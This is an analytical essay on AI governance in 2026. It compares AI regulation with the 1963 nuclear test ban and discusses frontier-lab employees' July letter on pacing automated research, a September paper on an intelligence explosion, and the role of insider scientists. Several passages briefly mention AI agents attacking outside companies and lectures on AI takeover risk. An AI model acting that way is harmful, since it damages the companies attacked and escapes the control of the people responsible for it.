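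The most important difference between nuclear testing and AI is who owned the technology. In 1963 the nuclear powers owned their bombs and test sites, and the people who ran the tests worked for them or for their contractors. Kennedy could announce in a speech that June that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and no company lost a product or its customers. But private companies build frontier AI, earn money from it, and know more about their unreleased models than any government. A president can restrict particular models on national security grounds, as Trump did in June 2026, but imposing a lasting duty on every developer normally takes legislation, which the developers can lobby against.

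The agreement that the United States and China reached in November 2024 fits this pattern. According to ITU, they agreed that people rather than AI will keep the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The promise covered weapons the two governments own, and neither had to restrain a company.

Verification is also harder for AI in some respects. A government could detect another country's atmospheric nuclear test without that country's cooperation, but it cannot easily tell what is being trained in a foreign data centre. In that respect, most AI research is like the underground tests that the treaty did not cover.

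### The letter of July and the paper of September

Some of the best-known opponents of the test ban worked at weapons laboratories. Edward Teller, of the Livermore laboratory in California, testified against the treaty in 1963. In 2026, by contrast, many scientists at the leading AI laboratories asked for restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in late July, soon had more than 1,200 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Its signatories warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

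Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Not all the signatories wanted a slowdown. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take.

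This breadth was possible because the request was limited. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories asked governments to prepare mechanisms, but not to use them yet. They also avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown". The letter contains no spending share, register, licence, liability rule or compute threshold. A government could meet the request by funding research into verification, as the Venice signatories had proposed in 2024.

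*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, was more specific. It considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The laboratory authors signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

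Several of Chan and colleagues' proposals develop the older demands. They suggest that governments consider making companies report how much of their research AI systems perform, how fast their models improve, and how they divide research spending between people and computing power. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to register models and training runs, but Chan and colleagues focus more on how companies use models internally. They argue that current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify what companies must measure. They also suggest putting outside auditors inside some companies, requiring safety measures as a condition of further development, and limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period. If a government set that limit low, it could be stricter than anything in the summit texts or the dialogue statements.

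They suggest tax incentives, prizes and computing power to support safety research if companies do too little, but do not ask for a third of research spending. The strictest duties would depend on a model's ability to do AI research, not the amount of compute used to train it. Their policy proposals include neither liability nor a market sanction. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours, a danger that the earlier statements did not discuss.

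The overlap in authorship shows which parts of the older group continued. The letter was open only to company employees.

| Scientist | Dialogue statement, 2023–24 | Consensus paper, 2024 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Letter, July 2026 | Paper, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes, as chair | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
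| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dawn Song | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jakub Pachocki | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jack Clark | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven people co-wrote both the consensus paper and the September paper, but none of them were among the consensus paper's four authors at Chinese universities. No author of the September paper lists a Chinese institution. The new group includes more people who know what happens inside American laboratories, but it can no longer claim to speak for scientists on both sides of the US-China rivalry.

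Governments have since moved toward the proposals in the letter and the paper, but mostly through voluntary measures such as the White House accord and the Paris Call. The letter was addressed to the United States, which signed only the accord. Neither the accord nor the Call creates the international effort to develop pacing tools that the employees requested. It is unclear from the dates whether the letter or the paper led to either one, because the attack on Hugging Face came first and gave governments a separate reason to act.

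### Whether refused demands shift the debate

Campaigners sometimes ask for more than they expect to get. The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is political analysts' term for the range of policies that a politician can support without seeming extreme. Even if a government refuses a demand outside this range, the demand may make a milder one look reasonable. If some scientists ask for licences, for example, a minister who proposes a register can present it as a compromise.

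Proposals that governments left out in 2023 have become easier to discuss. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted safety requirements tied to capability, and President Macron had revived the idea of a market condition. But the debate did not move steadily in that direction. Altman had called for licences before the first dialogue, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was milder than the Bletchley one, despite more than two years of demands. The sharpest change came after AI agents attacked outside companies. The scientists' proposals may have been useful then because they were already written, much as the idea of black boxes was available to Khrushchev, but the attack is the simpler explanation for the change.

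Citations provide limited evidence about whether earlier demands helped later ones. Chan and colleagues cite the consensus paper for its account of the dangers but not in their policy section, even though seven of them had helped to write it. They may have preferred newer and more detailed sources, but the pattern fits better with the consensus paper having mainly influenced how people describe the risks.

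The refusal of an ambitious demand can also lead later campaigners to ask for less. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months, and no laboratory did. The employees' careful choice of "pace" over "pause" appears to be an example of this narrowing. It may have been a sensible compromise, since few chief executives would have signed a call for an immediate pause. But if each new appeal asks for less to win more signatures, the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

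### Laboratory scientists and independent ones

Gardels argued in 2024 that only "disinterested scientists" who knew the technology from the inside could correct the balance between caution and ambition. Few people now are both disinterested and have inside knowledge. Chan and colleagues note that much of the evidence about automated research exists only within AI companies, so a university professor may have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. An employee can see more of the evidence but may own shares in the company and need permission to speak.

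Laboratory scientists get a faster response from their employers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the July letter the day it appeared, though Meta declined to comment. The two companies have also accepted independent evaluators, one of the measures in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. However, a company that agrees with its own chief scientist may not have changed its mind. Amodei runs Anthropic and signed the letter, so the company's support gave governments little information beyond what they could have learned from his own statements.

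It is less certain that scientists at AI laboratories have more influence with governments. They can tell a minister what their company is about to build, and they can say that a rule is technically possible because they would have to carry it out. Their support weakens the objection that regulation comes from academics who do not understand the industry, but it revives the suspicion that leading companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. The two groups' results are also not directly comparable, because the employees asked for less and did so days after a serious incident, when almost any warning would have received more attention than in 2023.

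The distinction between independent scientists and insiders is becoming less useful. Dawn Song signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta and the September paper as a professor at Berkeley. In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a series of public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover. He worked at OpenAI until 2021, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and still advises that agency (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He now leads a non-profit research centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he helps to oversee the company's safety practices. In the lectures he spoke only for himself and said that developers should probably slow down now. If the US government or OpenAI takes his advice, it will be hard to say whether he persuaded them as an independent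 scientist, a former official or a company insider.
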